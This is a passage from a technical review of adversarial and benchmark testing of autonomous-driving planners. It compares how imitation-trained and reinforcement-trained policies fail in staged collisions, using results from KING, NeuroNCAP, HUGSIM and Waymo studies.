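Even a perfect test of fault would not show why the victim failed. Missed detections can't explain AIM-BEV's crashes, but KING's two victims have several features in common, any of which could account for the failures they share. Each learned from a rule-based expert in ordinary CARLA traffic, receives one frame at a time, and uses the same kind of recurrent network to predict four waypoints.

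KING can show that these two imitation-trained policies are fragile, but not that learning by imitation made them fragile. Testing a policy trained another way, on the same inputs and in the same traffic, would help to isolate the effect of imitation. Hanselmann and colleagues mention policies trained by reinforcement learning as a subject for future work.

The expert's better record in KING doesn't show that it is safer than AIM-BEV, because KING searched only for AIM-BEV's mistakes and then tested the expert on the resulting scenarios. Suppose two policies each fail in 30% of traffic situations, and their failures are unrelated. A search against one policy collects situations in which that policy always fails, but the other policy fails in only 30% of them. The untargeted policy then looks far safer, although the two are equally good. A fair comparison needs a separate search against each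 policy, with the same budget and the same limits on the adversary.

### Attack methods in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods can test policies that KING's simulator couldn't run. UniAD and VAD learned from real camera images, so if they failed in CARLA's artificial towns, either the traffic or the graphics could be the cause. In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore generate realistic camera images from the simulated traffic at each step. The planner drives using those images, and its movements determine the next set.

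Generating images is slow, so they avoid KING's long series of trial runs and drive each scene only twice. In the first drive, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements while the system logs the ego vehicle's path. A prediction model trained on real traffic then proposes 32 possible paths for the adversary. Each path $\tau_i$ gets the score

$$\text{Score}(\tau_i) = p_i \; c_i^{\,w_c} \; e^{-w_j J_i} ,$$

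where $p_i$ is how likely the model considers the path, $c_i$ is higher the earlier the path would hit the logged ego vehicle, $J_i$ measures how jerky it is, and $w_c$ and $w_j$ are weights. The adversary follows the highest-scoring path in the second drive, in which the planner is free to react.

Across 500 scenes from Waymo's recordings, the share that UniAD completed fell from 86.7% to 39.8% when the adversary was present, and VAD's share fell from 80.6% to 40.8%. The runs without an adversary are a valuable control because they used the same image generator. UniAD did well in those runs but scored zero in most of the AlpaSim scenes that Gao and colleagues ran, which shows how much a planner's baseline depends on the simulator.

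The drop may not be entirely due to the planners. Geng and colleagues report no test of whether the crashes were avoidable. They also rule out poor images as the cause based on one example, although UniAD's object-detection score was 18.5 on their generated images, compared with 37.9 on real ones. Detection errors that are sometimes harmless in calm traffic can cause a crash when the missed car cuts in.

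*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) deals with unavoidable crashes while the adversary is still planning. An adversary that aims at the ego vehicle's current position tends to cause sudden collisions that leave no time to react. The paper instead compares the adversary's planned position with where the ego vehicle will be slightly later, which encourages the adversary to move in ahead of it. In the resulting motorway cut-ins and sudden stops, planners often braked late and didn't steer around the danger.

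With several cars involved, it can also be unclear which one caused the crash. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) allows only one adversary to hit the ego vehicle, while up to two others restrict its room to escape. What the paper calls attribution identifies the responsible adversary, but not whether the ego vehicle was at fault. The paper reports a 92.6% success rate against a vehicle that only repeats a recorded drive.

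Wu and colleagues' method, AdvScene, adds one car to a scene and chooses only its starting position, speed and heading. Ordinary driving policies then control every vehicle, so none of them drives adversarially. The method is meant to address a weakness in recorded data. In Waymo's motion dataset, the recording vehicle never moves in 20% of the scenes, and in 30% nobody is within 10 m of it at the start, so an attack that begins from such a scene has little interaction to exploit.

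AdvScene learns by trial and error which starting positions lead to collisions or near misses. Averaged over 12 combinations of driving policies, the ego vehicle caused a collision in 0.97% of the generated scenes, compared with 0.15% of recorded ones. Giving the ego vehicle a distant destination, so that it has to drive, had already raised the rate to 0.38% before any adversarial training.

These rates are far below KING's 82.5%, but they are shares of single runs, with no repeated search on each scene. The other cars also drove normally rather than steering for a collision, so a crash is stronger evidence against the victim. The ego vehicles followed hand-written rules or had learned by reinforcement learning, so AdvScene does not show how often an imitation-trained policy would fail in such scenes. Wu and colleagues also found that scenes tuned to one policy don't transfer to policies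 that AdvScene hasn't trained against.

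## Crash benchmarks: missed hazards and missing responses

When a camera-based planner hits another car, it may have failed to detect the car or detected it and driven on anyway. Geng and colleagues' attack on UniAD can't show which happened, because the planner detected objects much less reliably in their generated images than in real ones. Benchmarks with fixed crash scenarios are better for telling the two failures apart, because researchers can log what the planner detected in each run and then put a different planner in the same situation.

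### How NeuroNCAP stages a collision

In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) adapted the collision-avoidance tests of Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme for new cars. They trained a neural renderer on 14 drives from the nuScenes validation set to produce camera images from positions the recording car never occupied. They then removed the moving traffic and put one vehicle from the same recording on a collision course with the car being tested. If both vehicles keep their speed and steering, they collide after about four seconds.

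In stationary scenarios, the vehicle stands in the ego vehicle's lane, possibly at an odd angle. In frontal scenarios, it drifts out of its own lane and drives towards the ego vehicle, and the researchers say only steering can avoid a crash. In side scenarios, it crosses from a perpendicular direction, and the ego vehicle can brake or pass in front of it.

The test runs in closed loop, with the renderer supplying new images from each position the ego vehicle reaches. The inserted vehicle follows a fixed path and doesn't react. Ljungbergh and colleagues ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the inserted vehicle's position, heading and speed. They didn't search for changes that would make a particular planner crash, so a NeuroNCAP collision rate is the share of individual runs that end in a collision and isn't comparable with KING's 82.5%.

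Each run receives a score:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if there is no collision} \\ 4\,\max(0,\; 1 - v_i/v_r) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $v_i$ is the relative speed at impact and $v_r$ is the impact speed if the ego vehicle had done nothing. A car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 10 m/s and brakes late, hitting it at 4 m/s, scores 4 × (1 − 0.4) = 2.4. Both the score and the collision rate are averages over the three scenario types.

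Neither measure depends on whether the car stays on the road. Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues (2025) discovered this in *VaViM and VaVAM* when a faulty version of their driving model scored above 4 by leaving the road and never meeting the inserted vehicle. They added measures of progress and of distance from the intended path to their evaluation.

### A braking rule with the same perception

In 2024, Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD using their developers' released weights. UniAD normally includes a post-processing step in which a conventional solver moves the planned waypoints away from where the network predicts other vehicles will be. VAD has no such step, so the researchers added one and tested both planners with and without it.

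They also wrote a very simple planner that uses only the objects detected by UniAD or VAD. It brakes if an object is in a corridor ahead of the car and otherwise keeps a constant speed. The corridor extends 2 m to each side and as far ahead as the car travels in two seconds.

| Planner | Stationary | Frontal | Side | Average collision rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network only | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% | 0.73 |
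| UniAD with post-processing | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% | 1.84 |
| VAD, network only | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% | 0.66 |
| VAD with post-processing | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 2.75 |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% | 2.65 |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 68.7% | 2.67 |

The result is clearest in the stationary scenarios, where UniAD's network hit the standing vehicle in 87.8% of runs, while a rule using the same network's detections hit it in 9.6%. At 10 m/s, the corridor is 20 m long, and a car can stop within that distance by braking at 2.5 m/s². UniAD had therefore detected enough to avoid most of these crashes.

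The rule can't replace a planner. It can't steer, so it hit every oncoming vehicle, and crossing vehicles probably enter its narrow corridor too late for it to brake in time. With UniAD's detections, it still scored 1.80 in the frontal scenarios because braking reduced the impact speed. UniAD's network scored 0.10 in the same scenarios. The 1.6% of runs without a crash account for 0.08 of that, so the network barely reduced the impact speed in the other runs.

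Post-processing helped most with stationary vehicles and hardly changed UniAD's results in side scenarios. The solver moves each waypoint separately and doesn't fully allow for the ego vehicle's size, so some corrections still ended in a glancing collision. In other cases, the solver pushed later waypoints past the obstacle, and the car accelerated into it.

Poor rendering probably did not cause the crashes. UniAD's detection score on the original drives was 0.490 with real images and 0.489 with rendered ones. In the crash scenarios, UniAD detected the inserted vehicle in 83% to 98% of cases at distances of 5 to 25 m, depending on the scenario and distance. The rendered images contain visible errors when another vehicle is very close, but by then a planner should already have reacted.

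### Detected and still hit

UniAD and VAD date from 2023, and newer planners crash less often. In October 2026, Seyam and colleagues reported NeuroNCAP collision rates of 37.5% for DiffusionDrive and 28.0% for SparseDrive. For each run, they also checked whether the planner had detected the vehicle before hitting it.

A vehicle counts as detected if the planner's own detections include it in at least half of the observations made while it is 5 to 35 m away (a recall of at least 0.5). This gives four possible outcomes for each run, shown here for DiffusionDrive.

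| Scenario | Detected, crash | Detected, no crash | Missed, crash | Missed, no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Frontal | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Side | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All runs | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

DiffusionDrive crashed in 29.0% of all runs. It had detected the vehicle in 95.9% of those crashes (27.8% of all runs), and SparseDrive had done so in 95.8% of its crashes. The 29.0% crash rate is lower than the official 37.5% because it weights every run equally, whereas the official rate weights every scenario type equally. Seyam and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in planning, so they attacked and retrained only that part of each system.

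Because the choice of 0.5 is arbitrary, the count was repeated with thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. A stricter threshold moves some crashes from "detected" to "missed". The share of crashes counted as "detected" fell from 97.8% to 89.3% for DiffusionDrive and from 97.0% to 92.5% for SparseDrive, which does not change the conclusion.

However, the share of observations with detections is weak evidence of when those detections began. If a planner approaches a vehicle at a steady speed and first detects it at 20 m, it has detections over half of the range from 35 to 5 m and passes the 0.5 threshold. If the vehicle is stationary and the ego vehicle is doing 10 m/s, the ego vehicle still has room to stop. If the vehicle is oncoming at the same speed, they meet in one second. Some frontal crashes in the "detected" column may therefore have started with a late detection, though raising the threshold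 to 0.7 would only move the required first detection in this example from 20 m to 26 m.

"Planning failure" is also a broad label. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three causes of a collision: the planner misses the object, it detects the object but predicts the wrong motion, or it gets both right and still plans a bad path. Seyam and colleagues' count combines the last two. Wrong predictions could matter most in side scenarios. Ljungbergh and colleagues found that when a crossing vehicle was 15 to 25 m away, UniAD detected it in 96% of cases, but its prediction for three seconds later was roughly right in only 63%.

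Missed objects were more common in ordinary traffic. On nuScenes recordings, Xiong and colleagues found that 10.6% to 20.7% of predicted collisions involved an object the planner hadn't detected, with SparseDrive at 13.0%. They counted a plan as a collision if it came within a metre of another road user, used crowded scenes, and judged detection from a single moment. The single vehicle that NeuroNCAP puts directly in the ego vehicle's path is easier to detect, so the 96% can't be assumed to hold for these planners in general.

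### What kind of planning failure?

A basic behaviour-cloning loss contains no term for collisions, but UniAD, VAD and SparseDrive all train with an additional loss that penalises paths too close to other road users. The lack of a training incentive to avoid collisions therefore doesn't explain their failures well. VAD also has several terms meant to keep its plan consistent with what it detects and predicts, but Ljungbergh and colleagues conclude that this consistency didn't carry over to their scenarios. A shortage of dangerous encounters in the recordings could explain why, because a planner can learn little from the collision term about situations it never meets in training.

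Bartoccioni and colleagues suspect that imitation itself contributes to crashes. Their driving model, VaVAM, learns to imitate recorded paths using features from a video-prediction network. Larger versions trained on more data predicted human paths more accurately but tended to crash more often in NeuroNCAP's frontal scenarios. The crash rate was 44.4% for the smallest model with the least data and 56.8% for the largest model with the most data. The largest model also stayed closer to the intended path, with an average distance from it about 40% smaller than the smallest model's. The researchers think that models that imitate better follow the given path more rigidly, even when another car is coming along it.

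The evidence for this is mixed. The middle-sized model's collision rate rose from 48.4% to 70.0% when its training data grew from 116,000 to 139,000 samples, so the trend is noisy. A less accurate driver may also be out of position and avoid hitting an oncoming car by accident. The benchmark would record the same collision-free run as it would for deliberate avoidance.

A separate experiment supports the view that the networks contain useful information the planned path doesn't reflect. Xiong and colleagues left UniAD unchanged and trained a small monitor to predict from its internal features and forecasts whether the planned path would lead to a collision. When the monitor raised an alarm, the car braked to a stop. On NeuroNCAP scenes held out from the monitor's training, the collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%.

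Some of those avoided crashes were probably frontal. If a monitor prevented every stationary and side collision but no frontal ones, the average collision rate would still be 30.8%, based on the 92.4% frontal rate from the 2024 tests. This suggests that braking can avoid some frontal crashes after all, perhaps because the oncoming vehicle follows a fixed path and the ego vehicle stops before reaching the meeting point.

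Unlike UniAD, the monitor had the advantage of training on other NeuroNCAP crash scenarios. Emergency stops also carry little risk in the benchmark, because no traffic is moving behind the ego vehicle. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) gives an idea of the risk elsewhere. It added emergency braking to a learned driver that had caused a collision in 35 of 150 AlpaSim scenes. In those 35 scenes, the driver with emergency braking still caused a collision in 9, reached the full score in 9, and was hit from behind in another 11.

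### Replacing the planner and keeping the perception

A braking rule shows that a planner had enough information to stop, but not how well a complete planner would drive with the same information. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, November 2026) tested the latter by replacing UniAD's planner while keeping its perception network frozen.

Look built sixteen planners from standard robotics methods by combining four ways of choosing a path with four ways of choosing the motion along it. Each planner takes as input UniAD's detected objects, motion forecasts and road areas, plus the navigation command and the car's own motion. They receive no detailed map and no true positions from the simulator. Like UniAD's planner, they output six waypoints, which the same controller follows. Look tuned the planners' settings on 120 nuScenes training scenes, then used them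 unchanged in HUGSIM.

The comparison covers 436 HUGSIM scenarios. The driving score ranges from 0 to 100 and is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average rating for collisions, staying on the road, time-to-collision and comfort. UniAD's own planner, including its post-processing, scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen replacements scored higher and seven scored lower.

The best replacement scored 41.8. It uses hybrid A\* to search for a path made of arcs that a car can drive, then optimises steering and acceleration over the next three seconds while checking each planned position against the forecasts for other vehicles. Picking the best of sixteen results exaggerates the gain, but probably not by much, because the gain was 9.7 points with a standard error of 1.4, and another combination with the same optimiser gained 9.0. The standard error is probably too small, though, because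 many scenarios are variants of the same scene.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best replacement completed the route, and Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In 131, both planners hit a car, which leaves the cause undecided. In the remaining 20, the replacement hit no car but didn't complete the route.

Even the 31 are not perfectly matched comparisons, because the cameras record different views once the two planners drive differently, and the replacement may have received better detections from the same network. The replacement also starts more slowly, and it crashed within four seconds in 70 runs, compared with 125 for UniAD's planner. But slower driving doesn't explain most of the gain, which was only 4.0 points in scenarios where the replacement drove much more slowly and 14.6 where the two had similar speeds.

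| Inserted car | Gain from the swap | Standard error of the gain | Score with the best replacement | Score with UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers at the ego vehicle | −1.0 | 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |
| No inserted car | 8.1 | 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Drives in the same direction | 10.8 | 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| Crosses the ego vehicle's path | 15.1 | 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Comes towards the ego vehicle | 17.8 | 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
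| Stands still | 18.8 | 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |

The gain with standing cars matches the NeuroNCAP result. UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios. The replacement, which treats a detected standing car as an obstacle and plans a path around it, hit the car in 13.

The swap still doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, because it changes how the planner was made, its input (decoded objects instead of internal features) and whether it explicitly checks for collisions at each future position. Any of these could account for the gain. A network trained by imitation might do equally well with the same explicit check, or a different learned planner might do better on the same features.

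### Cars that steer at the ego vehicle

The only group without a gain is the one most like an adversarial attack. UniAD's forecasts miss the other car's turn towards the ego vehicle, so the replacement planner plans around a position where the car won't be. Whether they collide then depends largely on timing. In the cases where the replacement did worst compared with UniAD's own planner, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed when the other car arrived.

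A planner with no imitation training thus fails about as badly as the learned one against this kind of traffic, which weakens the case for blaming imitation when an adversary steers into an imitation-trained policy. Missing data could still explain both planners' failures, because the forecasting network also learned from recorded traffic, where drivers hardly ever aim at another car.

Many of these crashes may also have been unavoidable, as Look didn't test whether a safe path existed. Both planners scored around 13 out of 100, so scenarios that no planner could survive could be hiding a real difference between them. Look also didn't run the planners with the simulator's true positions to separate perception errors from planning errors. True present positions alone wouldn't fully separate them, because the turn would still have to be predicted.

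In KING's runs with four adversaries, the expert avoided most of the crashes that AIM-BEV had, so some cars that steer towards the ego vehicle are evidently avoidable. But the expert also had access to the other cars' current controls, which would help it predict the kind of turn that UniAD's forecasts miss.

### Two collision rates for SparseDrive

Seyam and colleagues' 28.0% for SparseDrive conflicts with the 52.7% collision rate that Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang reported for the pretrained planner on the same benchmark in *CriticalScenes* (November 2026). The two studies also differ on which scenarios are hardest. In Seyam and colleagues' results, SparseDrive scores lowest in side scenarios and almost the maximum in stationary ones. In *CriticalScenes*, frontal scenarios are the hardest and side scenarios the easiest.

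Seyam and colleagues publish scores, but not collision rates, for each scenario type. A crash lowers a run's score by 1 to 5 points, so each rate can be estimated as a range. The stationary score of 4.935 is 0.065 below the maximum, so SparseDrive crashed in 1.3% to 6.5% of stationary runs. The known average collision rate of 28.0% narrows the ranges for the other two types.

| Scenario | Score in Seyam and colleagues | Collision rate implied by that score | Collision rate in CriticalScenes |
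|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 4.935 | 1.3–6.5% | 56.3% |
| Frontal | 3.692 | 26–51% | 69.0% |
| Side | 3.399 | 32–57% | 32.8% |

The side results could agree. The stationary results can't, and they account for at least 16.6 of the 24.7 points between the two averages.

A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Theocharous and colleagues used the default 100 runs per scenario, or 2,000 in total, but Seyam and colleagues don't give their number of runs. NeuroNCAP rates vary between research groups. For UniAD with its usual post-processing, for example, they span 7.6 points: 68.7% in the original study, 66.7% in CriticalScenes, 63.9% in Xiong and colleagues' study and 61.1% in Bartoccioni and colleagues' reproduction.

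UniAD's rates in CriticalScenes are within about two points of the original ones for all three scenario types, which also suggests that CriticalScenes didn't use a harder version of the benchmark. Seyam and colleagues didn't test UniAD, so their set-up can't be checked the same way. Poor detection doesn't explain SparseDrive's higher rate in CriticalScenes either. SparseDrive detected the inserted vehicle there in 93.5% of observations between 5 and 35 m, slightly more often than in Seyam and colleagues' runs.

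A plausible cause is a difference in SparseDrive's own pipeline, which normally includes a step that marks down candidate paths likely to collide with other road users. Seyam and colleagues used the released pipeline unchanged, so their runs should include this step. Theocharous and colleagues don't mention whether they used it. Leaving it out could produce the pattern in CriticalScenes, since post-processing cut UniAD's stationary collisions from 87.8% to 34.8% and barely affected its side collisions. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has published a run of SparseDrive with and without the step on NeuroNCAP.

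If the guess is right, the lower rate is for a learned planner with a collision check, and the higher rate is for the network largely on its own. Only the higher rate would then provide much evidence about what SparseDrive learned from its demonstrations.

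## Imitation and reinforcement learning under the same adversary

Swapping UniAD's planner couldn't isolate the effect of imitation. A more direct test would be to attack, with equal effort, two policies that differ only in how they learned. Reinforcement learning is the usual alternative to imitation, so most of the relevant comparisons use it.

### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the policy drives and a reward function scores what happens. The reward might be one point for each metre of progress and minus 100 for a collision. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, training looks for the policy that maximises the expected total

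$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. When the policy follows another car too closely and hits it, the penalty makes the actions that led to the crash less likely next time. Behaviour cloning has no such feedback, but a policy trained from rewards may learn to exploit loopholes in them.

### One lead car, two followers

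In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) put an adversary in front of the ego vehicle on a straight simulated motorway. The ego vehicle could only accelerate or brake, and its task was to stay two seconds behind the adversary. The researchers tested two existing neural networks as its controller, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning.

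The adversary also learned by reinforcement learning. Its reward rose as the time gap between the cars shrank, so it gradually learned to provoke rear-end collisions. It could accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 6 m/s², within a fixed range of speeds. The road's grip varied at random between episodes. Because the adversary always drove in front, it couldn't ram the follower from behind or from the side.

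Each episode lasted five minutes or until a collision. For each follower and each of four speed ranges, the researchers trained a new adversary five times, with 2,500 episodes per run, for a total of 50,000 episodes against each follower. Each follower therefore faced a separate search with the same budget and limits, unlike AIM-BEV and its expert in KING.

The adversaries caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation follower and 16 with the reinforcement follower.

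| Lead car's speed range | Collisions per run, imitation | Collisions per run, reinforcement | Average episodes to first collision, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 486.6 | 0 | 563 |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 0 | 245 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 1.2 | 1,031 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 2.0 | 579 |

Both followers had trained at speeds of 17 to 30 m/s, so unfamiliar speeds can't explain the collisions in the first row. The successful adversaries first got the follower to speed up. One repeatedly accelerated and slowed until the follower was accelerating hard toward it, then braked as hard as it could. Another slowed both cars down, pulled away to its top speed, waited for the follower to chase it, and then braked.

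These manoeuvres exposed a flaw in the imitation policy. Whenever the gap was longer than two seconds, the policy kept accelerating to close it, even if the lead car was braking and already much slower. Accelerating is usually the right response to a long gap in calm traffic, so the policy may have learned a shortcut of the kind that changing one input can expose. Kuutti and colleagues didn't examine the demonstrations to check this.

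The follower could probably have avoided many of these crashes. If it is doing 30 m/s with a two-second gap, or 60 m, and the lead car has slowed to 17 m/s, it needs to brake at 13²/(2 × 60) = 1.4 m/s² to avoid contact. Even the slipperiest road in the test allows about 3.9 m/s². A follower that braked properly once the gap fell to two seconds would usually still have had room, so the imitation policy probably braked too late or too gently, as well as accelerating for too long.

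Earlier manual tests had not revealed this, and in them the imitation follower had appeared safer than the reinforcement follower. Each had driven for ten hours behind a lead car that performed hand-written manoeuvres, including emergency ones, and neither had crashed. The imitation follower's smallest distance to the lead car was 23.8 m and its shortest time gap was 1.74 s, compared with 7.8 m and 1.11 s for the reinforcement follower.

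The adversary needed an average of 245 to 1,031 episodes, depending on the speed range, before its first collision with the imitation follower. That is about 20 to 86 hours of driving, so the ten-hour test was short for finding a flaw like this one.

### What else differed between the followers

The ratio of 11,227 to 16 exaggerates the difference between the two policies. The researchers counted collisions while the adversary was still learning, and in each run the adversary usually settled on one kind of manoeuvre and repeated it. The 11,227 collisions came from 20 runs, so they may represent no more than about 20 kinds of manoeuvre.

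The 16 may also be too low, because with a speed range of 17 to 35 m/s, the first collision with the reinforcement follower came on average at episode 2,451 of 2,500. Those adversaries may have only just found a weakness when training stopped. The zero at 17 to 30 m/s is stronger evidence, because the follower's shortest gaps stayed near two seconds and the adversary was making little progress.

The reinforcement follower also had two advantages unrelated to how it learned. Its network had a memory layer, and its inputs included its own acceleration. The imitation follower had no memory and received only its speed, the speed difference and the time gap. Those inputs showed that the lead car was slower but not whether it was still braking, which can be inferred by a network with memory from changes in the speed difference.

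A large speed difference is reason enough to stop accelerating, so missing information doesn't fully explain the flaw. But the experiment can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of rewards, and it used only one trained network of each kind. Training the reinforcement follower's network to imitate recorded drives, with the same inputs, would have been a better comparison.

### Rewards and imitation on Waymo's recordings

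Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, compared four training methods on more than 100,000 miles of driving by Waymo's cars in San Francisco. They cut the recordings into ten-second segments and tested each policy in closed loop while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A run failed if the ego vehicle collided or left the road.

The first method was behaviour cloning. The second, MGAIL, is also an imitation method, but the policy drives in the simulator during training. A discriminator network learns to tell the policy's driving from the human's, and the policy learns to make the two indistinguishable. The third was reinforcement learning alone, with a penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge.

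The fourth method, BC-SAC, combines rewards with cloning by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

where the second term is the log-probability that the policy gives to the expert's recorded actions, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In familiar situations, both terms guide the policy. Where the recordings $\mathcal{D}$ have little to offer, the reward does most of the work.

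To find difficult segments, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which ones would lead to a collision or near miss with a Waymo planner driving. The table shows failure rates for policies trained on the hardest tenth of segments.

| Training method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Full test set | Route progress compared with the human, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
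| Closed-loop imitation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Both (BC-SAC) | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

BC-SAC, the combined method, had the fewest failures in the hardest segments. It had 38% fewer than MGAIL, the imitation method used for the paper's headline figure, and 55% fewer than plain cloning. About half of the improvement over cloning came with MGAIL, which trains in closed loop but uses no driving reward, so closed-loop practice seems to matter as well as penalties for danger. The comparison with cloning isn't exact, because the cloned policy chose from 217 fixed combinations of steering and acceleration, while BC-SAC chose from a continuous range.

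Reinforcement learning alone beat cloning only in the hardest 1%. On the full test set, it failed more often than any other method and covered only 71% of the distance. Some of those failures may come from the simulation, since a recorded car can't slow down for an ego vehicle that falls behind its original position. In one example, the reinforcement-trained car slowed in a junction and another car hit it from behind. BC-SAC had a similar problem. In 15 of the 40 BC-SAC failures that the researchers examined, another car hit the ego vehicle after it deviated from the recorded drive, compared with 6 of 40 for MGAIL.

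The choice of training data had about as much effect as the method. The cloned policy failed in 9.74% of the hardest cases when trained on all 6.4 million segments, 5.79% when trained on 400,000 difficult segments, and 7.66% when trained on only the hardest 40,000. Cloning therefore needed plenty of data as well as relevant data. BC-SAC needed less data, and failed in 3.61% of the hardest cases after training on those same 40,000 segments.

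Lu and colleagues used a different planner to choose difficult segments, but they didn't include an adversary, so none of the recorded cars changed course to exploit a policy's weaknesses.

Developers of camera-based planners often train a policy by imitation and then fine-tune it with rewards. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, point out that fine-tuning can make the policy worse, and that the policy's starting point may limit how much it can improve. Alternating between the two objectives can cause conflicting updates to the same network. Their method, PaIR-Drive, trains one branch to copy human paths and a separate branch to adjust a path for a higher reward.

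PaIR-Drive's second branch was also tested on the human drivers' paths. In NAVSIM scenes where the human driver had scored below 80, its adjustments raised the average score from 50.0 to 60.8. Some of the recordings show drivers on the wrong side of the road or running a red light, which an imitator would learn as correct. NAVSIM's traffic doesn't respond to the ego vehicle, so this improvement doesn't show how PaIR-Drive would handle an adversary.

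### Cloning against adversarial imitation

MGAIL is an adversarial imitation method, in which the "adversary" is a discriminator rather than another car. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, May 2026) compared one such method with two cloned policies, a feedforward network and a transformer. The adversarial imitator used the same network and supervised loss as the feedforward clone, but added a discriminator.

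The policies predicted a test car's path at three junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany, but did not control the car. The attack changed the 97 numbers that describe each scene, such as the car's heading and the positions of nearby road users, by up to 0.05 each. It used the network's gradients to choose changes that would push the predicted path as far off as possible. Without an attack, the predicted endpoints were within 9 cm of the true ones on average, but the stronger of two attacks moved them by metres.

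| Junction | Simple clone | Transformer clone | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.30 m | 6.80 m | 5.85 m |
| 2 | 7.99 m | 5.36 m | 7.97 m |
| 3 | 5.88 m | 6.81 m | 5.27 m |

Each method had the smallest error at one junction, so the results give no consistent ranking. According to the paper, the simple clone degraded most under this attack, but that is true only at junction 2.

No driver could carry out this attack, because it perturbs each input independently, including the code for a road user's type and the marker for whether that road user exists. The same limit of 0.05 allows a change of 5 cm in position and about 3 degrees in heading. The results are evidence of how sensitive the policies are to false inputs, not of how they respond to dangerous traffic.

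They don't contradict MGAIL's advantage over cloning in the Waymo tests either. That policy trained in a simulator, where its mistakes affected what happened next. Mohan and colleagues trained theirs on fixed recordings, so the discriminator scored the policy's predictions, but those predictions didn't change what followed.

### The same network trained two ways

Neither the motorway experiment nor the Waymo comparison gave every method the same network. In *From Imitation to Optimization*, Guillen-Perez (2025) trained one policy by cloning and another by offline reinforcement learning, using the same transformer design and the same recorded human drives for both. The offline method, conservative Q-learning, estimates the long-term reward of each action and is designed to give low estimates to actions absent from the data. The reward favours following the route and penalises discomfort and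 any time-to-collision below 2.5 s.

In 1,000 scenarios of ordinary logged traffic, the cloned policy collided in 31.1% and the reinforcement-trained one in 4.1%. The cloned policy's collision rate was thus 7.6 times as high, although the abstract's figure is 7.4. The reinforcement-trained policy succeeded in 54.4% of runs, compared with 17.3% for the cloned policy. The cloned policy often drifted off its path, and in one dense scene it drove in circles.

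The second policy trained only on recordings, so it hadn't learned from its own crashes. Its extra information came from the reward, which penalized short times-to-collision even in recordings where the human avoided a crash. A cloned policy can learn that these situations are bad only from how the human reacted. Cloning with an added penalty for short times-to-collision might achieve some of the same improvement.

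The cloned policy was also a weak baseline. It collided in nearly a third of ordinary scenes, even though its inputs included ten points from the path the human driver later took. Waymo's clones collided or left the road in about 4% of ordinary segments, which is close to the collision rate alone of Guillen-Perez's better policy. The comparison is rough because the scenes and simulators differ, but it suggests that a better clone would have narrowed the gap. About four in ten of the reinforcement-trained policy's runs also ended with neither a crash nor a success.

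A single independent researcher ran the study, and its traffic included no adversary. The results support the view that the training method matters for ordinary driving, but the 7.6 figure can't be applied to staged cut-ins.

### Reinforcement-trained planners since 2025

Newer planners trained from rewards perform much better than earlier ones. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a small network that, like AIM-BEV, plans from a top-down picture based on the simulator's true positions. At each step, its reward is

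$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T,$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed during that step, each $p_{i,t}$ falls below 1 for a minor violation such as speeding, and $T$ is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise. A collision also ends the episode, so the policy loses all the reward it could have earned on the rest of the route.

A simple reward leaves fewer loopholes. Some policies trained with an older, more complicated reward from a planner called Roach learned to wait at green lights, because they earned points for standing still once the light turned red again. This behavior resembles the inertia problem in cloned policies, but the reward causes it, not a misleading correlation in recordings.

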